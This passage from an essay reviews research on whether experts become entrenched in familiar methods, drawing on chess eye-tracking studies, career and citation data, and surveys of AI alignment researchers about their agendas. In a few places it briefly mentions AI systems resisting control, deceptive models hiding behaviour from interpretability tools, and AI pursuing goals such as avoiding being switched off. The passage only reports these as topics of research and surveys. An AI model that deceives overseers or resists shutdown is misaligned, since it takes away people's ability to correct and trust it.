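Bilalić and colleagues recorded players' eye movements to find out why they missed the shorter, three-move mate. Some squares matter only for the smothered mate and others only for the three-move mate, so the time a player spends looking at each set gives some idea of which solution the player is considering.

The participants were candidate masters. Everyone given the two-solution problem missed the shorter mate, and everyone given the one-solution problem found it. Players in the two-solution group said they were looking for something shorter, but their eyes stayed mostly on the smothered-mate squares while they searched. Players in the one-solution group at first looked about equally at both sets of squares, then concentrated on the correct set shortly before announcing the answer.

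On this account, a player who recognises a familiar pattern attends mostly to things that fit it. This makes the pattern look like the right one, and the player is unlikely to notice anything that suggests another. When Bilalić and McLeod told players that the shorter mate had been available all along, one insisted that it must have been a different problem.

These recordings also make it less likely that the whole effect comes from players stopping too soon, although the two-solution group had only five players. According to Bilalić and McLeod, those five took 37 seconds on average before settling on the smothered mate, about as long as fresh players of similar strength needed to solve the one-solution problem. Extra time did them little good because they spent it looking at the same squares.

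Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye-tracking with 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without a rating). They placed a familiar-looking attack in one corner of the board and the best move elsewhere. The familiar move was good but not the best in one position, and a blunder in three others. Both groups looked at the corner almost immediately, the experts after about 0.4 seconds and the novices after 0.7.

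When the familiar move was good, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. These players kept looking at the corner for the whole trial, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it, and both groups shifted their attention elsewhere.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players have a reason to look for another move when they see that the one they are considering loses, but not when it improves their position. If this is right, experts are more likely to stay with a method that works fairly well than with one that fails outright.

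However, the design leaves room for doubt because only one position had a good familiar move, and every player saw it before the three in which the familiar move was a blunder. That position may have been harder for some other reason, or players may have become warier as they went along. Sheridan and Reingold also had no one-solution version of it, so they can't say how many of the eight experts could have found the best move without the familiar one to distract them.

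In one position in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move led to a forced loss. Yet every group of experts except the masters did worse on it than on any other position, with 75% of the strongest players and 13% of candidate masters finding the best move. So players don't always reject a familiar move that loses. Presumably they have to notice that it loses, and the danger was harder to see in this position than in Sheridan and Reingold's.

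Looking time is also an imperfect measure of what someone is thinking. Experts who found the best move kept glancing back at the corner, apparently to see how their move would affect the pieces there. The total time spent looking at the corner would count some of these glances as fixation. Sheridan and Reingold could tell the two apart because the glances were short and frequent, while players who were stuck looked for longer at a time.

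### Changed rules and misleading knowledge

The chess players in these experiments never had to learn anything new, but other studies have tested what experts do when the task itself changes. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary of the results, changes to the game's deep structure disrupted experts more than novices, while superficial changes to its appearance disrupted novices more. The experts lost part of their advantage in the altered game but still played better than the novices.

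Jennifer Wiley used a word puzzle, the Remote Associates Test, in which people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. For example, the answer to "plate", "broken" and "shot" is "glass". Someone who follows baseball may think of "home plate" and get stuck on "home", which also goes with "broken" but not with "shot". Wiley found that people who knew more about baseball did worse on puzzles where this knowledge suggested a wrong answer and didn't help them find the right one, and that fixation grew with the amount they knew.

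A similar study had a less secure result. Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt found that waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than people with less experience of serving drinks at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. They suggested that servers are used to thinking about water relative to the glass, which helps them avoid spills. But in a more controlled replication in 1997, Ross Vasta and colleagues found that people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

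Bilalić and colleagues object that none of these studies tested experts in their own domain. Bridge with different rules is a new game in which nobody is yet an expert, and carrying drinks is a different skill from judging angles. Baseball fans are experts at answering questions about baseball, not at finding remote associations. The studies therefore show that knowledge can interfere with a neighbouring task, but they don't show that experts are inflexible.

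This objection is right about expertise in general, but it matters less for alignment. If AI systems change so much that an agenda no longer fits, its specialists also become non-experts in the new problem. The bridge study suggests that their old knowledge may both help and hinder them compared with a newcomer. An experienced interpretability researcher who moved to designing evaluations might make mistakes that a beginner wouldn't, and still design better evaluations overall.

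The objection also has less force against a study of tax law. Garry Marchant and colleagues ran three experiments in 1991 with experienced tax practitioners and introductory tax students. According to Trinh, new rules interfered with the practitioners' reasoning and worsened their performance, while the students learned quickly and improved. Coping with regular changes in tax rules is part of a practitioner's job, so it would be odd to say that the practitioners had left their domain. However, students have more room to improve, and the practitioners may still have done better than them despite the drop.

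Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner found that expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread when the same problem was presented in different contexts. Bilalić and colleagues compare these firefighters to the candidate masters, who knew the shorter mate but could use it only in the right setting. One senior firefighter, somewhat like the grandmasters, solved a problem that confused all the other experts.

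Radiologists face the closest professional equivalent to a two-solution problem. After finding one abnormality on an X-ray, they often miss others. Bilalić and McLeod say that radiologists spot the missed abnormalities immediately when these appear alone, which suggests that the obvious abnormality kept them from seeing the rest. Sheridan and Reingold note, however, that researchers still disagree about the cause.

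Experienced professionals also differ in how well they match their thinking to a problem, an ability that Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni (2018) call "cognitive flexibility". In *Cognitive flexibility and adaptive decision-making*, they asked experienced decision makers to think aloud while working on different kinds of problems. The better performers tended to rely on quick, semi-automatic thinking when a problem was well structured, and to deliberate when it was not. This is evidence against treating habit as a fault in itself, since they used habits where habits worked. The study compared experienced people only with each other, so it can't show whether experience made anyone more or less flexible.

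### From chess to research

A chess problem removes most of the complications that make researchers' behaviour hard to interpret. Players had no salary or reputation to lose by choosing the three-move mate, and no sound reason to prefer the five-move one, since their task was to find the shortest. The smothered-mate experiment is therefore good evidence that a familiar solution can block a better one in experts even when nothing else holds them back. It is not evidence of entrenchment, because moving one bishop removed the block, apart from a delay of about 40 seconds.

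The same simplicity makes it hard to say how strong the effect would be over a two-year project. A researcher has months to think of another idea, and colleagues or reviewers may suggest one. But extra time helps only if the researcher's attention shifts, and the eye-tracked players kept looking at the same squares. The players also knew they were looking for the shortest win, a strong hint to keep searching that researchers don't get when their method produces a publishable result. Some of these differences would weaken the effect and others would strengthen it, so we can't use the three standard deviations measured in chess as an estimate for research.

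Feedback probably matters more than time. A researcher whose SAE produces features that seem to make sense is like a chess player whose familiar move appears to improve the position, whether or not the features explain the model's behaviour. Sheridan and Reingold's results suggest that people are most likely to stay with what they know in this situation.

The finding that the strongest players are the least affected is encouraging, but it is unclear who their equivalents in alignment would be. A grandmaster's rating reflects the results of many games, whereas a senior alignment researcher's standing reflects publications, citations and colleagues' opinions, none of which directly shows whether they chose the right method. If the better approach to an alignment problem lies in another discipline, a leading specialist may be more like Wiley's baseball fans than a grandmaster.

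## What careers and publication records show

Unlike the chess experiments, publication records cover decades of choices that affected researchers' salaries and reputations, and they include far more people than a laboratory could test. But they contain only published work, so if a biologist studied the same enzyme for twenty years, we can't tell from their papers whether they ever considered leaving it.

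### The pivot penalty

Researchers or groups that pivot, meaning they move to a different topic or method, usually lose some influence. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, using 25.8 million scientific papers. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, the papers date from 1970 to 2015 and cover 154 fields, and the team also analysed 1.7 million US patents.

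Hill and colleagues measure how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cites with those the author cited before. They calculate each journal's share of the citations in both sets, then take the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares, which is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the lists have no journal in common. The size of the pivot is 1 minus this similarity.

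Suppose a researcher's earlier papers took 80% of their citations from journal A, 20% from journal B and none from journal C. The researcher's new paper takes 20% from A, 20% from B and 60% from C. Then:

similarity = (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.6) / (√(0.8² + 0.2²) × √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6²)) ≈ 0.37

pivot = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

Hill and colleagues count a paper as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots, meaning those closest to the researcher's earlier work, were hits 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for papers with the largest pivots.

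Part of this gap is a selection effect, since researchers who move a lot may attract fewer citations anyway. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the penalty was smaller but still there. The smaller penalty is more relevant to someone deciding whether to move, but its cause is still unclear. A researcher might pivot because a grant has ended or a collaborator has left, and either could hurt the next paper whatever its topic.

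*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) summarises a review of an earlier version of the paper for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. The reviewer praised the data but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field, and suggested that changes in what journals prefer or the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. Timing seems important because if readers take longer to notice a newcomer's paper, an early citation count will make it look worse than it is.

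In alignment, the journals a researcher cites would be a particularly unreliable measure of how far their work has moved. An interpretability researcher who gave up SAEs to design evaluations might go on citing the same few machine-learning conferences and so hardly register as having moved. An agent foundations researcher might register a large pivot just by rewriting an old theorem for economists, without having changed their mind about anything. The size of the penalty in other sciences is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for changing agendas in alignment.

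The pivot penalty is good evidence that switching topics has drawbacks. But Hill and colleagues measured it in people who moved, and entrenchment is supposed to explain why others stay. Even perfectly open-minded scientists would lack experience in a new topic, and their papers would probably do worse. Those who foresaw this might sensibly stay where they were, as in the persistence model. To show entrenchment, the records would have to include researchers who stayed when they would have done better to move, and some sign that they had misjudged the alternative.

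Entrenchment might even account for part of the penalty. A researcher who takes up a new topic but keeps using their old methods could do badly because those methods don't fit. Citation counts don't show whether a researcher did badly for this reason or because they chose the right methods but hadn't yet mastered them.

### Researchers who had a reason to leave

Most pivots are voluntary, which makes them hard to interpret. Hill and colleagues therefore also examined "push" events, in which knowledge that researchers had relied on proved unreliable. They looked at scientists who had built on someone else's paper before it was retracted. These scientists moved further from their earlier work, and the impact of their research fell.

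This is some evidence against severe entrenchment, because the scientists did respond when a result they had relied on was retracted. However, a retraction publicly announces that a particular result can't be trusted. An alignment researcher is more likely to see disappointing results accumulate gradually, while colleagues disagree about what the results mean. People who respond to a retraction might still fail to notice this gradual change.

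Political pressure can also push scientists out of their usual topics. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. They compared 6,926 of these scientists with 13,685 similar ones whose foreign collaborators all came from other countries. After tensions between the US and China rose, the scientists with Chinese collaborators received 17.5% less federal funding per year than the comparison group. They also moved further from their usual topics, and many did so before winning any new grant, so they weren't just following money they already had.

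Switching topics seemed to help. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in federal funding between the two groups among scientists who switched, whereas those who kept their old topics lost more than their counterparts. But in the most politically sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology, scientists who switched lost even more funding. Junior scientists were perhaps somewhat more willing to switch, but only senior scientists recovered funding by doing so.

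Experienced researchers can evidently change topic when staying would put them at a disadvantage, and a senior researcher's standing may make it easier to raise money for something new. But these scientists had a political reason to move, and nothing suggested that their methods had stopped working. They could keep using those methods on a new topic, just as an interpretability researcher who lost funding for work on language models could train SAEs on models of proteins. Their change of topic is therefore weak evidence that they changed how they think. The scientists also chose whether to switch, so those who did may have been the ones with the best prospects elsewhere.

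### Changing discipline before a PhD

Studying applicants to PhD programmes can show what disadvantages changing subject has for people with little reputation and few professional contacts to lose. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications to one large public research university between 2013 and 2023. They measured how far each applicant's last degree was from the programme they applied to by comparing the language of research papers in the two subjects. They found that 38.5% of applicants were changing subject.

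Applicants who moved an average distance from their subject were 5.3% less likely to receive an offer than those who stayed in it, after accounting for grades, test scores, the programme and several other differences. That is a drop of 0.80 percentage points from an overall rate of 15.0%, about the same as for an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. A recommendation from someone who had published in the target field appeared to remove about three-quarters of this penalty. The reduction was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on two others.

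Students who had changed subject also took longer to finish. At any given time, pivoters graduated at a rate 10.7% lower, on average, than students who had stayed in their subject. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 19% lower. Xiang and colleagues found no clear difference in how much the two groups published or how often others cited them. Pivoters were also no more likely to be among the top fifth of their cohort in citations, so there was no sign that a few highly cited pivoters made up for the slower progress of the rest.

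Changing subject may have held pivoters back, even though their publication records equal their classmates'. If admissions committees demand more of applicants from other disciplines, those who get in should be stronger in ways that the data don't capture, and without the change they might have outperformed their classmates. Or they may have been no stronger and lost nothing. We can't tell which from the records, because they don't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

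Xiang and colleagues point out that applicants face the penalty before they have developed the expertise, reputation and networks whose loss might explain it in established scientists. They suggest that the cause is missing training or a perceived poor fit. This matters for alignment because many people enter it from other disciplines. A mathematics graduate who struggles for a year in a machine-learning group may only need to learn what their colleagues learned as undergraduates, though a supervisor might blame a mathematician's habits of thought.

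Comparisons between veterans and newcomers have the same problem. A newcomer from another discipline has no ten-year commitment to an alignment agenda, but is still putting time and effort into learning the field. A veteran may therefore outperform a newcomer without having a better approach. If both keep their current approaches, the newcomer may be doing so only to avoid repeating that effort.

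### What happened when mathematics sped up

The end of the Soviet Union gave economists and management researchers an unusual chance to test the common assumption that specialists suffer most when a field changes quickly. Soviet mathematicians were far ahead in some subfields, but the government restricted their travel and kept them from publishing abroad. After 1989, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly gained access to their results. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a problem had stumped him for 20 years until he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such questions.

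*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, by Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, compares specialists and generalists among 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union, using publications from 1980 to 2000. All had published at least four papers in the 1980s. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields, while generalists were in the most diversified tenth. Diversification was one minus the square root of the sum of the squared shares of a person's papers in each subfield. Someone who divided their papers equally between two subfields would score 0.29, roughly the threshold for a generalist.

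The researchers then compared the 10% of mathematicians most exposed to the new Soviet results with the rest, before and after 1989. They counted each paper as one plus its number of later citations, so widely cited papers counted for more.

| Comparison | Relative change in citation-weighted output after 1989 |
|---|---|
| Specialists compared with generalists, less affected areas | −22% |
| Specialists compared with generalists, most affected areas | About +43% |
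| Generalists in the most affected areas compared with generalists elsewhere | −37% |
| Specialists in the most affected areas compared with specialists elsewhere | +16% |

The specialists' relative performance was 83% better in the areas that had sped up than in the others (1.43 / 0.78 ≈ 1.83). Most of that difference came from generalists falling behind. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that specialists could absorb the new results faster and see which gaps in the subfield those results filled. Specialists also became more attractive as collaborators, so some of their success may have come from joining better teams or getting more attention.

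Soviet mathematicians who emigrated might have skewed the comparison by competing for jobs, so Teodoridis and colleagues repeated the analysis for Japan, where they knew of no such immigration, and found the same pattern. Their results also held when they matched 2,038 specialists with an equal number of generalists who had similar records before 1989.

This is good evidence against the idea that rapid change is always bad for specialists. But the Soviet results added to a subject whose older theorems remained true. A specialist in Fourier analysis could use a new Soviet theorem alongside everything they already knew, and knew from their training where to apply it. By contrast, the new bridge rules made parts of the players' knowledge misleading.

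Some changes in AI add to alignment researchers' methods, and others undermine them. If someone publishes a better way to train sparse autoencoders, interpretability specialists will probably benefit most, as specialists did in mathematics. But specialists in reading models' written reasoning could lose their main source of evidence as models change. We therefore can't predict much about how specialists will fare from the speed of AI progress alone.

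The study's output data also don't show whether specialists were flexible thinkers. In the fast-moving areas, frequent new results may have kept them from settling into fixed habits, as Dane would predict of a changing environment, or they may merely have had more knowledge to combine with those results. In the slower areas, specialists may have fallen behind because they had become rigid or because they had used up the best ideas in their subfield. The generalists' breadth was also limited to theoretical mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence about someone who moves from mathematics to machine learning.

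### Science and funerals

Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up familiar with it. People have shortened this to "science advances one funeral at a time." The saying combines the claim that established scientists rarely change their minds with the claim that their fields move on after they die. The second claim could be true even if the first were false.

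Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the second claim using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still publishing or receiving grants shortly before they died, at an average age of 61. The researchers took papers that each scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. An algorithm then found other papers with similar content, and the researchers treated each resulting set as a subfield. Because the algorithm ignored who had worked with or cited whom, a subfield could include people the scientist had never met.

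One star was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. His 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores led to 72 related articles. The researchers matched papers like this one with similar papers by stars who were still alive, including one on hepatitis C from the same journal that year. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by other researchers rose by 8.6%. Both changes grew over time, and within five years the other researchers' additional papers made up for the collaborators' decline. Publication rates in the affected and comparison subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, and the main results held for sudden deaths, which nobody could have prepared for.

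A disproportionate share of the new papers were highly cited. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers in the top 1% by citations, and no more in the bottom quarter. Most of the increase came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though few were new to science. They wrote about the subfield's mainstream topics but drew on ideas from outside it and on more recent research. They generally did not overturn the subfield's accepted views.

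Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In line with this, papers by non-collaborators increased by 13% in the subfields of the more cited stars but by only 4%, which could be due to chance, in those of the less cited ones. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the stars kept competitors out by controlling money and journals, because only three of the 452 had recently sat on the committees that assess grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals.

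The star's friends may have continued to deter outsiders. Outsiders seemed to enter a subfield less readily if its remaining researchers formed a close-knit group or shared a narrow set of ideas, or if the star's collaborators sat on grant committees. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because the subfields also differed in other ways and many of the differences in entry were not statistically significant.

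The deaths therefore support Planck's view of how fields change much better than his view of why. Azoulay and colleagues did not measure whether the stars had become rigid. A brilliant scientist who changed their mind every year might deter competitors just as effectively, simply by being so good. The collaborators may have declined because they couldn't think beyond the star's approach, or because they had lost the person who supplied the ideas, equipment or funding.

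If something similar happens in alignment, an agenda could stagnate even if no one in it is entrenched. A newcomer with a promising alternative might avoid an agenda that a famous researcher dominates, so the researcher would never hear the idea. But the size of the effect may differ from that in the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues caution against extending their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Agent foundations research resembles pure mathematics more than laboratory biology.

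### Whether older scientists resist new ideas

Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested Planck's first claim in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by asking whether younger scientists had accepted Darwin's theory of evolution more readily than older ones. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes a study that followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. The journal reports that age had no influence on whether they accepted the theory. Other accounts of the research on Darwin's theory call age a minor factor, or say that the scientists who rejected the theory were on average about ten years older.

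Both descriptions can be true, because a noticeable age gap can go with a weak influence of age. If equal numbers of scientists accepted and rejected the theory, the two groups' average ages differed by ten years, and ages within each group had a standard deviation of 15 years, age would account for only about a tenth of the variation in who accepted it. Many older scientists would have accepted the theory and many younger ones rejected it, so age alone would be a poor predictor of a particular scientist's opinion.

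Geologists' response to plate tectonics fits Planck's view even less well, because older geologists accepted the theory earlier than younger ones, according to Hektoen International. Established scientists may find it easier to support an unpopular theory because they have secure jobs and less need to please anyone. If so, fear for their careers could make young researchers look more rigid than they are. Fondness for old methods could also make older researchers look more rigid than their colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues, who cite the Darwin study and two others, conclude that tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept major new theories.

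Darwin's theory and plate tectonics were so famous, however, that scientists in the relevant fields could hardly avoid hearing the arguments for them. A scientist may eventually accept a famous theory and still overlook less conspicuous ideas that would improve their daily work. The biomedical literature offers a test of this. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* uses the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 to identify new ideas and the papers that built on them. Younger researchers were more likely to try out new ideas, as one would expect if knowledge became more rigid with experience. But young researchers also have less invested in older ideas and may need something new to make their names.

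The teams most likely to try newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. In biomedicine the first author usually does most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory. If experience only made people rigid, an experienced supervisor should have made a young researcher's work less adventurous. Perhaps the supervisor recognises which new ideas are worth trying, while the junior author has the time and motivation to learn them. Well-funded laboratories may also attract the most ambitious young scientists, in which case the supervisor's judgement might contribute little.

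*Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011) finds that the age at which Nobel laureates made their great discoveries varied more over time than between fields. The shifts followed changes in how long scientists trained and how much of the best work was theoretical, and they were especially large in physics around the time quantum mechanics emerged. They are hard to explain simply by ageing minds becoming steadily less flexible, since minds presumably aged in much the same way throughout the century. When a new theory makes part of the older training unnecessary, young physicists have less to catch up on, so they could gain on their elders even if the elders were equally willing to learn.

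Age is a rough substitute for expertise in a particular approach. A 55-year-old physicist who took up interpretability last year has less experience with sparse autoencoders than a 28-year-old who has trained them since university. If using a method for years makes people rigid about it, the younger researcher should be more entrenched, but someone who compared only their ages would predict the opposite.

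## What surveys and interviews of alignment researchers show

Most surveys of alignment researchers have asked for their opinions more than what they studied or how long they have worked on an agenda. The most direct evidence that people with different skills end up on different agendas comes from a training programme's admissions data.

### Who gets into which agenda

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model scored empirical research applicants on five attributes, and those who did well could apply to individual "streams", whose mentors ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts these streams into families and estimates how closely each score was related to mentors' choices.

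The table below converts those estimates into odds ratios. A figure of 3.2 means that an applicant who scored one standard deviation higher on that attribute, and the same on the others, had 3.2 times the odds of being ranked by at least one stream in the family.

| Streams | Ranked / applied | Research skills | Mathematics | Software engineering | Machine-learning engineering | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
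| Interpretability | 41 / 604 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 60 / 699 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| AI control and oversight | 59 / 627 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Interpretability mentors favoured mathematicians with strong research skills. Mentors in oversight and in AI control, which tries to keep systems safe even if they resist, leaned towards software engineers with good soft skills.

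These estimates are rough. Interpretability streams ranked only 41 people, and the calculation covers 325 of their 604 applicants because the others lacked complete scores. MATS also writes that control streams counted mathematics strongly against applicants, although its own estimate for mathematics is slightly positive.

Mentors made these choices before the fellowship began, so the pattern is a selection effect. MATS's scoring formula adds to it. Research skills make up half of an applicant's total score, but MATS multiplies that half by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is only adjacent to the streams they applied to, and by 0.6 if it is distant. Someone with perfect marks and distant experience would therefore score 80% of the maximum. That may be sensible for a fellowship, which leaves little time for retraining, but it steers people towards agendas that resemble their previous work.

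Applicants may also choose research areas that fit their backgrounds. In a comment on a survey by AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, a MATS representative described the interests of 719 applicants to two earlier cohorts. Interest in mechanistic interpretability skewed most toward men, and interest in AI governance skewed most toward women. The representative suggested that this might be because men made up about 80% of the software engineers and physicists, while women made up about 60% of those from the humanities.

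This explanation uses gender as a stand-in for academic subject. MATS could test it directly by comparing applicants' subjects with their interests. Its published education figures, in *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, give only the level of applicants' degrees, so they don't distinguish a master's in mathematics from one in computer science.

### What researchers think of the agendas

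*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is the most recent survey of people in senior positions. It covers 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risks. In February 2026, each could name up to three of 14 fields as most in need of significantly more resources. Only 15% named technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth, well behind advocacy and policy. Respondents may have thought technical research already had enough money and people, so the result doesn't show that they thought little of it.

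The survey did not break down its results by training, but opinions varied with AI timelines. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Two researchers with identical degrees could disagree about priorities because their forecasts differ, so anyone studying the effect of training would have to ask about timelines too.

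One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of beliefs, then promoted essays arguing for some of the priorities that ranked highest. An organiser agreed that the event had selected for such beliefs but thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about technical research in more detail. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 took part, and listed 105 research areas. Respondents rated areas from 1 to 5 for importance (how much solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (how much progress $10 million could buy in two years). Each area's score was the product of its two average ratings. Six of the top ten areas involved evaluating dangerous capabilities, while several areas of machine-learning theory, such as why very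 large networks work as well as they do, ranked near the bottom.

Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main expertise. This does not show that they favor evaluations because evaluations suit their skills, since O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had published in each area, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. People who work on evaluations therefore probably supplied many of the high ratings for evaluations. Likewise, people who know machine-learning theory probably gave it its low ratings, which is hard to explain if specialists simply overrate their own subject.

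If everyone overrated their own area by the same amount, the ranking of areas would still be right. O'Brien and colleagues hoped this was roughly true, but they couldn't check because the responses were anonymous. The definition of tractability also favours evaluators, because they can usually show measurable progress within two years. The samples are also tiny, and the top area's perfect score for importance came from just three people.

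Researchers don't necessarily trust the popular agendas. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which works on making AI compassionate towards all sentient beings, polled 14 researchers on alignment controversies, then ran the same polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the field's discussion takes place. The researchers were nearly evenly split on whether deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, averaging 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5. CaML reports that 84% of the forum users who voted agreed that they would.

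Many of the 14 specialise in animal welfare or in the risk of AI causing suffering on a vast scale, so their average is a poor guide to what alignment researchers in general think. CaML doesn't report what each of them studied. It would be more informative to know whether people who have spent years on interpretability have more faith in it than equally well-informed people who haven't.

### The field in 2024

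AE Studio's 2024 survey gives a fuller picture of alignment researchers, though it is now more than two years old. AE Studio recruited about 125 of them, mostly through posts on two online forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response.

These researchers considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising work, followed by other kinds of prosaic alignment. They were less enthusiastic about having AI systems solve alignment for us, and least enthusiastic about theory. They also predicted this order accurately when AE Studio asked what the community as a whole believed. The people McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 had similar views, and were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, evaluation from the outside and governance.

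AE Studio suspects that researchers preferred evaluations and interpretability because these offer quick, measurable and prestigious results, which would be a form of streetlighting. It may be right, but the neglected approaches it pursues would mostly count as theory, so it has a motive to think the field undervalues theory. The survey can't settle this because it recorded which agendas people found promising, but not how they reached that opinion.

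The same respondents generally thought that existing research covered the plausible approaches poorly and was not on track to solve alignment before AGI. This is some evidence against the crudest form of entrenchment, in which people believe their usual methods are enough. But researchers who want new ideas may still start every project the same way, much like the chess players who missed the shorter mate.

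More than 55% wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary. In their written answers, they named cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, philosophy and several other subjects, but few proposed a practical way to bring these in.

Most respondents had not been in the field long enough to become entrenched in an alignment agenda. The majority were under 30, and only about 40% had worked on alignment for two years or more. If their preferences came from rigid habits of thought, most must have acquired them during their degrees or in earlier jobs. One commenter suspected that the survey had attracted unusually junior people. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents received funding for their research and that some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known organisations.

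### Personality and exposure

AE Studio also gave respondents standard questionnaires about personality and moral values. It then trained an algorithm to predict their opinions on alignment from their scores, and the predictions were significantly better than chance. For example, self-control was the most useful score for predicting whether someone saw promise in controlling AI systems.

A trait can predict people's opinions better than chance and still predict them poorly. AE Studio gives sizes for only a few of its results. In one of these, people who preferred smaller rewards sooner to larger rewards later were more favourable to theory, with a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in opinions about theory. A correlation this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, but AE Studio looked at many relationships and could expect a few such coincidences.

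Personality could still produce a link between researchers' training and their agendas that has nothing to do with what they learned. Adults' personalities change fairly slowly, so someone who enjoys abstract puzzles might study mathematics at 18 and take up agent foundations at 25 for the same reason. That person would perhaps have chosen agent foundations even after a degree in physics.

The data are public, but AE Studio mentions no question about academic subject in its description of the questionnaire. The respondents are anonymous, so nobody could look up their degrees. Researchers could still use the data to test whether people with more years in alignment rate the agendas differently, or whether those who think alignment requires a technical degree value theory less. With 125 people, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.25 or larger, so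 a null result would not rule out a modest effect.

Some researchers may also ignore an agenda because they have never encountered its ideas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The people least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried about AI. This kind of ignorance could be mistaken for entrenchment, but a few hours of reading might correct it.

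Field's results are some evidence against the idea that working in machine learning makes people overrate its methods. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, whether existing approaches to machine learning could produce AGI. Academics averaged 2.40 and people in industry 2.29, while AI safety researchers averaged 3.57. However, only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. People who expect current methods to lead to AGI also have more reason to go into safety research. And Field grouped people by occupation, so a safety researcher in this sample might well have a degree in machine learning.

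### Whether researchers change their minds

Interviews can go further than surveys because the interviewer can present arguments and check later whether they had any effect. In early 2022, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the risks of advanced AI, then emailed 86 of them five or six months later. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) reports that, of the 82 who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

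Experienced researchers can evidently reconsider a subject after an hour's conversation. But almost none of these researchers worked on alignment, so they had no alignment agenda to give up. They also reported their own change of mind to the person who had tried to interest them in the subject, and Gates did not compare them with researchers who hadn't had the conversation.

What people said in interviews was only loosely connected to what they did. None of those who took new action at work had said they would be interested in alignment research. Questionnaires about willingness to switch may therefore be a poor guide to who switches.

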